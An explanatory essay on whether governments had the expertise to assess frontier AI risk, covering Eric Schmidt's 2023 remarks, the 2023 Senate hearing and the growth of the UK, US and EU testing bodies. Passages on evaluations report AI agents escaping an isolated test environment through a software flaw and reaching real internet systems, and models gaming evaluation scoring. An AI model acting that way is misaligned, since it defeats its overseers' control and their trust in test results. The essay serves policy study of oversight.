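# Government expertise on frontier AI risk: the 2023 claim that it was lacking, and the teams built since

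## What assessing a frontier AI model requires, and who in government does it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People use the models to write text and software, analyse data and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Since 2023, Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a body to judge how dangerous such models are. In May 2023, as the first of these bodies was taking shape, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said that nobody in government could get AI oversight right. Whether he was right depends on what assessing these models requires.

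### Why nobody can read a model's abilities off its design

A frontier model gets its abilities from training, not from rules written by engineers. Developers choose a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers (the weights), run enormous amounts of text through it, and use an automatic procedure to adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. A later round of training rewards the answers and actions that the developer wants. Researchers can trace some of the mechanisms inside the trained model, but they can't yet inspect its weights and list what it can do. Developers can forecast fairly well how prediction error will fall as they add data and computing power, but they forecast much less well which practical skills will appear and when.

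Assessors have to test the finished model, and its generality makes that harder. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contrasts frontier AI, which can serve many purposes, with conventional tools that perform one specific task. An inspector can tell what to check from a conventional tool's purpose. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press compared AI testing to car safety, where US government researchers crash cars with dummies inside into walls, publish the data and set national standards. Those researchers know in advance what a crash is and roughly what a human body can withstand, while someone testing a general-purpose model first has to work out which harm to look for.

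What a model can do also depends on its setup. The same model achieves more with a web browser, a place to run code, several attempts or better instructions. Passing a test therefore shows that the model has an ability, but it may fail only because the tester didn't know how to bring the ability out, a task evaluators call elicitation.

### One assessment, from start to finish

A government assessing an unreleased AI model must first choose which risks to test for, such as whether the model would help criminals break into computer networks. In Britain that choice fell to the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (UK AISI for short). In *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report he wrote as the institute's chair, Hogarth (2024) named four lines of testing: misuse by human attackers, starting with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattack; effects on individuals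 and society; systems that act semi-autonomously; and the strength of the safeguards that developers add. Under autonomy he listed the abilities to self-replicate, deceive people and create more powerful models. These are the usual ingredients of what researchers call loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can't stop it.

The American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a narrower remit. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" the centre is to focus on. Loss of control isn't among the examples. The two governments' lists differ because each reflects what that government thinks is worth worrying about, so no measurement can settle which is better.

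The next step is the test itself, called an evaluation. Evaluations cover what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can get out of it despite its safeguards. For cyberattack, engineers can build a practice network with hidden weaknesses, give the model an attacker's tools and ask it to retrieve a file from the far end. Each task is pass or fail, so to measure ability on a scale, they rate tasks by how long a skilled person would need for them. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that, in tests UK AISI published that May, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well ahead of the trend. Doubling every five months is slightly more than a fivefold rise in a year. At that rate, tasks five times as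 long as the best model can reliably complete would be too easy within twelve months, so testing teams have to keep building harder ones.

Biology has no equivalent practice range, because nobody can responsibly ask a model to help make a dangerous pathogen and then see whether it works. Testers instead use questions about laboratory practice that a working virologist would find hard, or trials in which novices attempt a harmless procedure with and without the model's help. These tests measure the danger only indirectly, and people can reasonably disagree about how well they reflect it. Tests for loss of control have a similar weakness. The AI Security Institute examines how capable systems are of doing AI research, copying themselves, manipulating people and evading attempts to control them. These abilities could contribute to a disaster, but no such disaster has happened, and it isn't obvious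 how they would combine to cause one. No single team has all the skills to write such tests. By February 2024, according to Hogarth, the institute was working with more than twenty outside organisations, including FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for biology.

The team also needs access to the model, preferably before its public release, when testing is called pre-deployment testing. The weights normally stay on the developer's computers, and the testers send queries from outside. An ordinary customer account is not enough, because a model's refusal to plan a break-in doesn't show whether it could plan one. Testers want a version with some safeguards turned off, along with the findings of the developer's own staff. At the AI safety summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. Access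 in Britain and the United States still depends on such agreements, but the European Commission has had legal powers to evaluate models since August 2026.

Government testers know less about a model than the firm that built it, a problem economists call information asymmetry. The developer knows what went into the training data, how its internal tests came out, and which near-misses its staff fixed or hushed up, while officials know what the firm tells them and what they can find out by testing. Pre-deployment testing narrows this gap, but where access is voluntary, the firm has a large say in how much officials learn.

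Running the tests was more or less mechanical for older models, but it has become harder because current evaluations often involve agents, meaning models that act through software tools over hours or days. The same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task many times and then read, or use other software to read, very long logs. They also have to keep the agent inside the test. Over the summer of 2026, Narayan reported, agents in evaluations and development work at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. One used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and some reached real systems on the internet. In UK AISI's case, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Narayan thought existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly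 have prevented all of it. If so, the technology can be tested more safely, but the people running the tests, including the government's own, did not take enough precautions. UK AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated, published its findings and began to tighten its test environments.

If a model takes over a practice network in three runs out of ten, assessors still have to work out what the result means. The network may have had no defenders watching it, as a bank's would. The model may have found a shortcut through the scoring instead of solving the task, a problem common enough that the US centre's research blog has a post on cheating in agent evaluations. Better tools might have raised the three to seven. Criminals may also be able to do as much already. Hogarth framed misuse as the extent to which AI systems "meaningfully lower barriers for human attackers", and judging that requires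 knowing what real attackers want, what they can do today and where they get stuck. Intelligence agencies hold a good part of that knowledge.

Someone has to decide how much risk is too much before anyone can judge whether even a well-founded result is alarming. The Commons committee put the lack of a defined limit first among ten gaps in British arrangements. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants ministers to set the limit, UK AISI to supply the evidence and a separate regulator to enforce the rules.

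Finally, the testers have to tell someone who can act, such as the developer, who can strengthen the safeguards, a cyber defence agency, which can warn the owners of vulnerable systems, or a minister. At the end of November 2026, UK AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They stressed how uncertain they were, but believed that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham then quoted this conclusion to a parliamentary committee (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Warning the Prime Minister doesn't mean that anyone can hold back a release. UK AISI is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out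 that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

### Four kinds of knowledge, and what governments had in early 2023

Every step of an assessment requires machine-learning engineering. Engineers have to get the model working with its tools, draw out its best performance, build the enclosure it runs in and notice when a score looks wrong. People mostly learn this skill at the companies that train frontier models, because hardly anyone else has one to practise on.

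Assessment also requires subject knowledge. A model can produce a laboratory protocol that reads well but fails at a step only a bench scientist would spot, and a plan to attack a power company's network likewise needs a specialist to check it. Classified threat information provides a baseline of what hostile groups and states can already do. Even an excellent evaluation will go unused without knowledge of law and administration. Someone has to draft an access agreement that a company's lawyers will sign, know what the testers may publish and which official has the authority to act, and write a two-page briefing that a minister will read.

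The best evidence of which of these governments had in early 2023 may be whom they had to bring in from outside. UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement from that September, names the seven advisers to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of UK AISI. Three were British security officials: the director of GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), the deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security. A former chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges brought medical expertise, and the Prime Minister's representative for the Bletchley summit linked the work to the diplomacy. The two machine learning specialists, neither of them a civil servant, were Yoshua Bengio, an academic, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Centre, a non-profit. The Taskforce's first research director came from Oxford,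 and a later one from Google DeepMind.

Britain seems to have had the classified information, the administrators and the subject experts, though the experts worked in agencies that had little to do with AI. It lacked people who had worked on frontier models. The United States looked similar, probably with more expertise on weapons. NIST lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies as partners of its AI centre, and all of them existed long before people worried about chatbots. The centre leads only unclassified evaluations, so it depends on those partners for classified ones.

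The European Commission started with plenty of lawyers and long experience regulating technology companies. But the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gives as one of its reasons that it was "necessary to develop expertise and capabilities at Union level". The decision names no intelligence service among the AI Office's partners, and under the EU treaties national security remains the responsibility of the member states. The Commission was almost certainly the worst placed of the three to assess classified threats.

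The missing engineers mattered more than their share of the list suggests, because the other experts can't apply their expertise to a model that nobody can operate properly. A weapons scientist, for example, will underestimate a model if the tests they see don't bring out its full capabilities.

State capacity is political scientists' term for a government's ability to do what it has decided to do. For frontier AI, it means being able to judge the risks without taking the developers' word. Expertise is one part of that. A government with excellent researchers still lacks capacity if no company will give them access to a model, or if nobody with authority reads their results. A strong law also does little if the government has no staff to apply it.

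Building capacity risks regulatory capture, in which a regulator or policy comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Even without bribery, officials who rely on companies for colleagues, information and access can gradually adopt the companies' view of which dangers are real and which demands are reasonable. UK AISI recruits technical staff from industry laboratories as well as from universities and non-profits, and NIST describes its centre as industry's "primary point of contact" within the US government for testing. Someone worried about capture would look at these arrangements first, though it's hard to see how either body could do its job without them.

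### The three main bodies

| Body | Start | Names | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | June 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce; Frontier AI Taskforce (7 September 2023); AI Safety Institute (November 2023); AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Directorate of a government department; not a regulator; no statutory right to see models |
| The US centre | November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (3 June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (autumn 2026) | Unit of the Commerce Department, within NIST; works through voluntary agreements |
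| EU AI Office | Decision of 24 January 2024, in force 21 February 2024 | No change | Part of a European Commission directorate-general; supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act |

The June date for Britain refers to when the Taskforce's chair took up his post. Ministers had announced the money earlier in the year. The AI Security Institute's website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but this may be out of date, since the Commons committee now scrutinises a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

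The American institute's name has changed with government policy. President Biden's executive order on AI led to the original institute. The Trump administration dropped the word "safety" in June 2025, when it turned the centre's focus towards US competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The latest name matches an order of late September 2026 that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order defines the new term as the same technologies as the old one, so the change of name doesn't imply that the centre now tests something different. The new name was in use by 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move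 to White House* carried a report that three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House.

Of the three, only the AI Office is responsible for enforcing a law against developers. Its founding decision gives it the tasks of developing methods to evaluate general-purpose models, watching for unforeseen risks and investigating possible breaches. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that they include the power to fine. Three weeks after they took effect, the Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler judged these less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", might suggest.

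## What industry and government figures said in 2023

Between April and October 2023, Schmidt, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, several US senators and the British prime minister gave their views on whether governments understood AI well enough to oversee it. They disagreed more than short quotations suggest. Schmidt spoke first and most bluntly, though he had formed his views on the subject well before ChatGPT.

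### Schmidt's position, 2019 to May 2023

Schmidt had chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress chartered to study what AI meant for national security. Its final report, in March 2021, recommended a "modest down payment" of $40 billion on AI, according to Hetzner in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to*. On the Hoover Institution's *The Pacific Century*, Schmidt said the commission's most important conclusion was that America was not yet ready to win the coming AI competition, with China close behind.

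In another conversation at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, Schmidt said the country had "huge issues around talent" and that much of it was "misapplied". This sounds like a complaint that capable people were in the wrong jobs, which is milder than saying that the government had none. On competition with China, he wanted the government to be better organised, and the commission proposed a technology competitiveness council under the vice president to improve coordination.

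He had long been more cautious about regulation. VentureBeat (2019) reported that in October 2019 he urged governments to hold back as the AI industry grew, and told a questioner he would be careful about building any additional regulatory structure. That was three years before ChatGPT came out, so the difficulty of understanding large language models can't be his whole reason for wanting restraint.

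In late March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt opposed the pause because he thought it would help China. But he also told ABC News on 2 April that the industry faced a "reckoning" over how to make sure AI helped without doing harm (Fortune, 2023). Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*, quotes him as telling the Australian Financial Review four days later that a government response "today" would be "clumsy", because "there are very few people in government who understand this stuff". This was the first of his two well-known judgements on government. He wanted the companies to meet as soon as possible, agree on guardrails and try voluntary guidelines first.

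In the same interview, Schmidt said that large models develop "emergent behavior we don't understand", and worried that companies would rush products out without knowing what they were doing. He had made a related point to a House subcommittee, where he made light of a European requirement that AI systems in critical uses explain themselves. He said that today's systems can't do this, and that teenagers can't either. (Futurism puts that hearing in early May, but *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2023) is dated 8 March.) He evidently thought that industry's understanding also had large gaps, though smaller ones than government's.

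Schmidt made the stronger statement in an interview with Jacob Ward, broadcast on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 14 May. Ward asked whether AI needed guardrails. According to Futurism, Schmidt said he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries", since "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible", and added, "There's no one in the government who could get it right." The programme's own post that day quotes the remark about non-industry people in almost identical words.

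Hetzner reports that, in the same interview, Schmidt objected to "premature regulation", which he said governments always write in a restrictive way. He preferred an agreement among the "key players" not to race to the bottom. He also wanted international agreement on which behaviours were bad enough to need guardrails.

In five weeks, "very few people" had become "no one". More importantly, the claim had changed from few people in government understanding the technology to nobody outside the industry being able to understand it. A government can address the first problem by hiring, but hiring doesn't obviously help with the second. Schmidt never explained the difference, and he may simply have been speaking loosely on television.

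His word "premature" implies that government should regulate eventually. Two days later, discussing AI's effect on social media on CNN's *First Move with Julia Chatterley* (2023), he said government would have to regulate manipulative material if social media companies didn't police it. He noted that Europe was trying to get ahead of the problem, thought the United States should do the same in a way consistent with free speech, and said "the government needs to be a bit more aggressive". In an article for The Atlantic, he and a co-author had proposed that platforms verify their users, label AI-generated material, disclose more data and accept some liability for content, and that the minimum age for full access to the internet rise to 16.

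The two interviews are compatible if Schmidt thought lawmakers could handle labels and age limits but couldn't yet judge what a frontier model might do. He did tell Chatterley that systems able to improve themselves would raise different regulatory problems, to be dealt with after the current ones. On another occasion, in The Record's *US needs an AI czar to help regulate risky technology*, he said that most governments were "screwing it up" on AI regulation, and he suggested a new government post as a remedy. The NBC sentence alone makes him seem more opposed to government than he was.

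### The Senate hearing of 16 May

The Senate hearing at which Altman testified opened about an hour after *First Move* went on air. CNN's correspondent Donie O'Sullivan expected the hearing to be superficial, and recalled lawmakers asking "pretty clueless questions" at earlier hearings about Facebook and Twitter. Unlike Chatterley, he was inclined to be lenient this time, since the people who build AI models don't fully understand them either.

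Altman told senators that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" as models became more powerful, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass a set of safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards, so that the decision would not be left to the company or the agency alone.

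Kennedy had begun his question by asking the witnesses to assume, among other things, that many members of Congress don't understand AI and that this might not stop them from plunging in and regulating it badly. After hearing Altman's plan, he asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules himself. "I love my current job," Altman replied. Kennedy then asked if there were people who would be qualified, and Altman offered to send recommendations. The exchange was good-humoured, but Altman was offering to suggest people to run a body that would license his own company.

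Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, returned to staffing near the end of the hearing. He had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including twenty years as Connecticut's attorney general, and said that for every success in government regulation there were five failures. Congress could create ten new agencies, he told the witnesses, but without resources, by which he meant "scientific expertise" as well as dollars, "you guys will run circles around them". His warning resembled Schmidt's statement on NBC, but it applied only to an agency without scientists, and he wanted one that had them.

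Some of his colleagues were more worried about Congress's pace. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said "we're not designed for" innovation and rapid change, because the Senate exists to slow things down. Peter Welch wanted a standing commission because he had concluded that "it's impossible for Congress to keep up with the speed of technology". Lindsey Graham also favoured an agency that would be "more nimble and smarter than Congress".

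Others doubted that agencies would do much better. When Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, suggested relying on existing regulators, Christopher Coons answered that they lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed. She agreed. She still preferred to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, but she wanted Congress to make sure it had the skills to do so. Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they oversee, an objection that would apply even to an agency full of experts. He cited a century of American history as evidence and proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies.

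Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, disagreed most directly with the view that outsiders can't judge. He told the senators that even the makers of current systems "don't entirely understand how they work", and wanted scientists from outside the companies to examine models before wide release. He wanted the process to resemble drug approval, in which a company has to make a case that its product is safe and qualified external reviewers assess it. Altman also asked for independent audits, so both men must have thought that enough competent outsiders existed or could be trained.

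The following week, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the authority to audit companies or make spot checks. *How three tech insiders view AI regulation* (Moon, 2023) compared this proposal with Schmidt's position and that of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who wanted governments to develop policy frameworks that anticipated harms as well as benefits. The heads of two leading AI companies were publicly asking for government rules, while a former head of one of them was advising government to wait. The companies may have had their own reasons for asking, but none of the three proposals depends on government continuing to lack expertise.

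### The British replies

The British government defended its expertise when it still had very few AI specialists. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, given on 12 June, Sunak (2023) told technology companies that they could trust the people in charge to understand what they were trying to do, and promised a partnership with "a government that gets it". The government had £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce and a commitment from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to give early or priority access to their models for safety research. But when Ian Hogarth arrived that month to chair the Taskforce, the department housing it employed one frontier AI researcher.

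Hogarth gave that number himself in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published on 7 September. He also quoted Schmidt's NBC remark, which called the technology "enormously complicated", and wrote that Schmidt had "captured the state of state capacity in frontier AI". He therefore seems to have accepted the remark as a fair description of the situation, but he argued that it had to change. He wrote, "This cannot be true if society is to successfully navigate" such rapid progress, and the rest of the passage is about hiring.

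Hogarth's report also brought a remark by Altman into the discussion. According to the Taskforce, Altman had recently suggested that the public sector had a "lack of will" to lead on innovation, and had asked, "Why don't you ask the government why they aren't doing these things". The main text doesn't give the occasion or explain what "these things" were. As quoted, the remark is about government's failure to build or invent things. It doesn't mention regulation or whether officials could understand a frontier model, so it is weak evidence of what Altman thought about either. Hogarth took it as a challenge and claimed "an abundance of will".

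The fullest reply came on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). Sunak started from the fact that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He said that they didn't always fully understand what their models might become capable of, and that competition gave them a reason to move fast. He didn't want them "marking their own homework", a phrase Hogarth had used in September, and he argued that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security". This last point reversed Schmidt's claim that outsiders couldn't know what the technology made possible, since Sunak was saying that companies couldn't know enough about the threats.

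But Sunak agreed with Schmidt about legislation. Schmidt had advised in April against rushing in without understanding, and Sunak said Britain wouldn't rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". They differed over who should build that understanding in the meantime. Schmidt left it to industry, while Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute that would examine and test new models inside government.

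### Four claims and what would count against them

These statements contain at least four different claims, and evidence against one may not refute the others. For example, a government could employ excellent scientists and still take two years to act on their findings.

The most modest claim is that few people in government understood the technology at the time. Schmidt said so in April, and Hogarth's account of his own department supports it. Kennedy put a version of it, about Congress, to the witnesses as a hypothesis. Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls ChatGPT 'watershed moment' for AI* reported that Speaker Kevin McCarthy had MIT experts give members of Congress a crash course that spring. Showing that Schmidt was wrong in April 2023 would require finding a fair number of officials who could already build or test frontier models and whose jobs let them use that skill.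 Later recruitment has made the claim out of date, but it could still have been true when he made it. Counting recruits is also not enough, because they have to be good enough for their assessments to hold up when others check them.

Hogarth's lone researcher might have been an exception to Schmidt's "no one in the government", but that reading is probably too literal. Schmidt was speaking on an American programme and presumably had Washington in mind. He also said "get it right", which requires more of an official than understanding the technology.

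Only Schmidt claimed that nobody outside the industry can understand what is possible. The strongest evidence against his claim would be outside testers finding a serious ability or weakness that the developer had missed, or predicting one correctly. Blumenthal mentioned a small precedent at the hearing, NIST's scorecards for face recognition software. They show that a government body can usefully measure a commercial AI product, though face recognition is a single task.

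A developer's praise for government testers is weaker evidence. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the Trump administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process" in September 2026. He was being interviewed at an event by the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs the US testing centre, so he would have had reason to be polite whatever the review had found.

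The word "outsider" is also ambiguous. An engineer who leaves Google DeepMind to test models for the British government could count as an outsider or an insider. If she is now an outsider, a single competent hire refutes Schmidt's claim. If her years in industry make her an insider for life, no hire could refute it, and the claim means only that people learn about frontier models by working on them. That is mostly true, but it wouldn't stop a government from employing such people. A more defensible version would be that knowledge becomes outdated quickly once someone leaves a lab and loses access to unreleased work. Former lab staff who can still test new models competently after several years in government would be evidence against that.

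Durbin and Welch said that the legislature was too slow to keep up, which could be true even if every senator were an expert in machine learning. Welch thought an agency could solve the problem, so he can't have meant that all of government was too slow. One way to test whether government is too slow is to measure how long after a model gains a dangerous ability a government team detects it, and how long after that someone with authority acts. If officials regularly do both before the model is released, or before criminals can use it, speed isn't the obstacle. Passing a law quickly would be weaker evidence, because a law can be out of date by the time it takes effect.

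The remaining claim, that government lacks the will, rests on Altman's remark as the Taskforce quoted it. Senators said nearly the same of Congress when discussing social media. Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to seize that moment", and Coons pointed out that it had failed to pass data privacy rules even though industry was asking for them. The failure on privacy is hard to explain mainly by ignorance, because Congress had had years to learn about the subject.

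Speeches and new institutes are weak evidence that a government is willing to act, because they are easy to announce. Funding that lasts beyond one budget is better evidence, and delaying a product over its maker's objections would be better still. Sunak's choice to build a testing team and put off legislation could have reflected either reluctance to act or a plan to legislate once ministers had learned enough from the testers. In 2023 it was too early to tell which.

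## The policy arguments built on the claim

People who accepted in 2023 that government lacked expertise in frontier AI could use that premise to support at least four policies. Schmidt wanted the companies to set their own limits first. Altman wanted a licensing agency. He never disparaged officials as bluntly as Schmidt did, but a new agency makes sense mainly if the existing ones can't do the job. Sunak wanted testing teams inside government before any new law. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed that governments license private companies to do the regulating. The premise alone can't settle which policy was right, because each also depends on a further assumption. Those assumptions are the easiest parts of the arguments to challenge.

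### Let the companies set the limits first

With the unspoken steps filled in, Schmidt's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Only people in the industry understand what frontier models can do.
2. People who don't understand a technology write bad rules for it, usually too restrictive.
3. So government should not write the rules yet.
4. The companies know enough to choose reasonable limits, and they will choose them.
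5. So the companies should set the limits first.

Schmidt's wording left it unclear whether only developers had the necessary expertise at the time or only they could ever have it. If the gap was temporary, the argument would hold only until government had learned enough, but if it was permanent, nobody outside the companies could ever check whether they were keeping to their limits. Schmidt's advice to try voluntary guidelines first suggests he meant a temporary gap, but he gave no date or condition for ending the arrangement.

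Neither reading supports the assumption that the companies will choose reasonable limits. A company can know where a limit should be and still have reasons to ignore it. Schmidt's proposed agreement against a race to the bottom would be unnecessary if knowledge alone kept companies careful. Each company would also gain by breaking the agreement, and on his account only its competitors could catch it. Competitors may be able to do this, since they have the expertise and a motive to complain, but they also have secrets of their own and a shared interest in keeping the limits loose.

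The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long taken a similar approach to certifying aircraft, delegating much of the checking to manufacturers. Boeing's own engineers approved parts of new designs on the FAA's behalf. The argument for this, similar to Schmidt's, was that Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone and the FAA didn't have enough specialists to check everything itself.

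Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false readings from a single sensor on each triggered MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS, or been involved enough, to assess it independently. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency.

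The person in the simulator had the expertise and understood the danger very well, but had no working channel to anyone with both the authority to stop the aircraft and no stake in its schedule. Hiring more experts would not have been enough, because the committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's urging. Hadfield and Clark call the FAA's oversight "grossly underfunded and inadequate" and note that government inspectors had reported the problem repeatedly before the crashes.

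The comparison has limits, because American air travel became remarkably safe during the decades when the FAA delegated work to company engineers. But the FAA still missed the danger of MCAS, despite having detailed standards, a legal duty to certify each design and the power to ground a fleet. Schmidt proposed relying on company judgement without any of these.

A more defensible version of his argument treats company limits as a first draft of the law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper, argues for much stronger government powers but still calls self-regulation an important first step. Companies can try out safety practices quickly, and regulators can later make the good ones compulsory. European product safety law has worked a bit like this since the 1980s, with technical standards supplying the details that the legislation leaves out. This version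 of the argument requires government to build the ability to judge the companies' limits while the companies are still writing them.

### License the developers

A licensing agency would let government refuse permission before anything goes wrong. The argument, mostly as Anderljung and colleagues develop it, is this:

1. Frontier models may have dangerous abilities that nobody expected, and nobody can recall a model once copies have spread.
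2. Penalties after the event may therefore come too late.
3. So a developer should need permission before releasing a model, and perhaps before training it.
4. Existing agencies lack the knowledge to decide who should get permission.
5. So government should create an agency that has it.

Anderljung and colleagues describe two kinds of licence. A deployment licence, like drug approval, would require the developer to show that a model meets safety standards before wide release. A development licence would apply earlier and could require, for example, protection against theft and a risk assessment before a new training run. Their reasons for starting this early are that someone may steal a model before release and that companies often use models internally before selling them. They compare the development licence to the special certificate that American law requires for testing an experimental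 aircraft. They wanted licences only for the highest-risk activities and thought that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

Licensing had support beyond OpenAI. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, telling the Senate that "we need a licensing regime", and describes a framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley that would make licences conditional on testing before deployment, risk management and incident reporting. The institution these politicians were endorsing existed mainly as an analogy with the regulation of drugs and aircraft. According to the paper, nobody had yet set out a detailed scheme and assessed whether it would work.

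Staffing is the most awkward problem for this argument, because if government lacks expertise, it is poorly equipped to run an agency that must approve or reject every frontier model. Anderljung and colleagues concede much of this. They call expert staffing crucial and warn that without it, information asymmetry can lead to regulatory capture and weak enforcement. They thought TechCongress, a programme that places technologists with members of Congress, was promising but unlikely to be enough.

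Some of the suggested safeguards against regulatory capture would make hiring harder. One is a "cooling off" period before a former regulator can work for a regulated company, which may deter an engineer who expects to return to a lab in two years. Another is rotating staff between roles, which moves people on just as they become useful. The safeguards may still be worth having, but they would probably require higher salaries or leave fewer candidates to choose from.

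The agency would also have to work fast. When no severe risk has been found in a model but considerable uncertainty remains, Anderljung and colleagues suggest extra restrictions and careful monitoring, perhaps for twelve months. At the pace Narayan reported, the cyber tasks that leading models can complete would become about five times as long in that time. By the end of the monitoring period, the agency would be confident in its view of the model, but few people would still be worried about it.

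Advocates of licensing can reply that it shifts the burden of proof. An ordinary regulator has to discover the danger, while a licensing agency can withhold approval until the applicant produces convincing evidence of safety. Judging a safety case takes less expertise than building one, and only a handful of companies would apply. I find this a persuasive answer to the complaint that the agency would need as many engineers as OpenAI, but the MCAS problem remains, because the agency would still need people good enough to notice that the applicant had left out the simulator test.

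The other big objection is that licensing protects incumbents. A company with a compliance department can absorb the cost of applying more easily than a start-up can, and Altman, who was asking for licences, ran the company with the best-known product. Anderljung and colleagues warn that licensing could unintentionally concentrate power in the licensed companies. They suggest subsidising smaller developers and initially exempting any model trained with less than about 10^26 computing operations, an amount that only rich companies could afford.

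The exemption is a good reply, but it weakens over time. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold will eventually miss dangerous models. The white paper considers lowering the threshold to keep up, but that would bring in smaller developers who were meant to be exempt.

### How companies influence AI policy

The worry about incumbents is the classic theory of regulatory capture, which economists usually trace to George Stigler in 1971. In that theory, established companies persuade government to impose strict rules that keep newcomers out. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly to include rules that are too weak.

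The researchers conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees, who were anonymous, included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, researchers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were American, and four of the interviews were with people at European or British organisations. The researchers contacted nobody who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

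In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. They identified direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence through academia in ten, the management of information (usually by withholding it) in nine, and status in seven. One expert described company executives who dismiss outside experts as out of date and present "the builders" as the people who really understand AI. Schmidt had said something very similar on television the year before.

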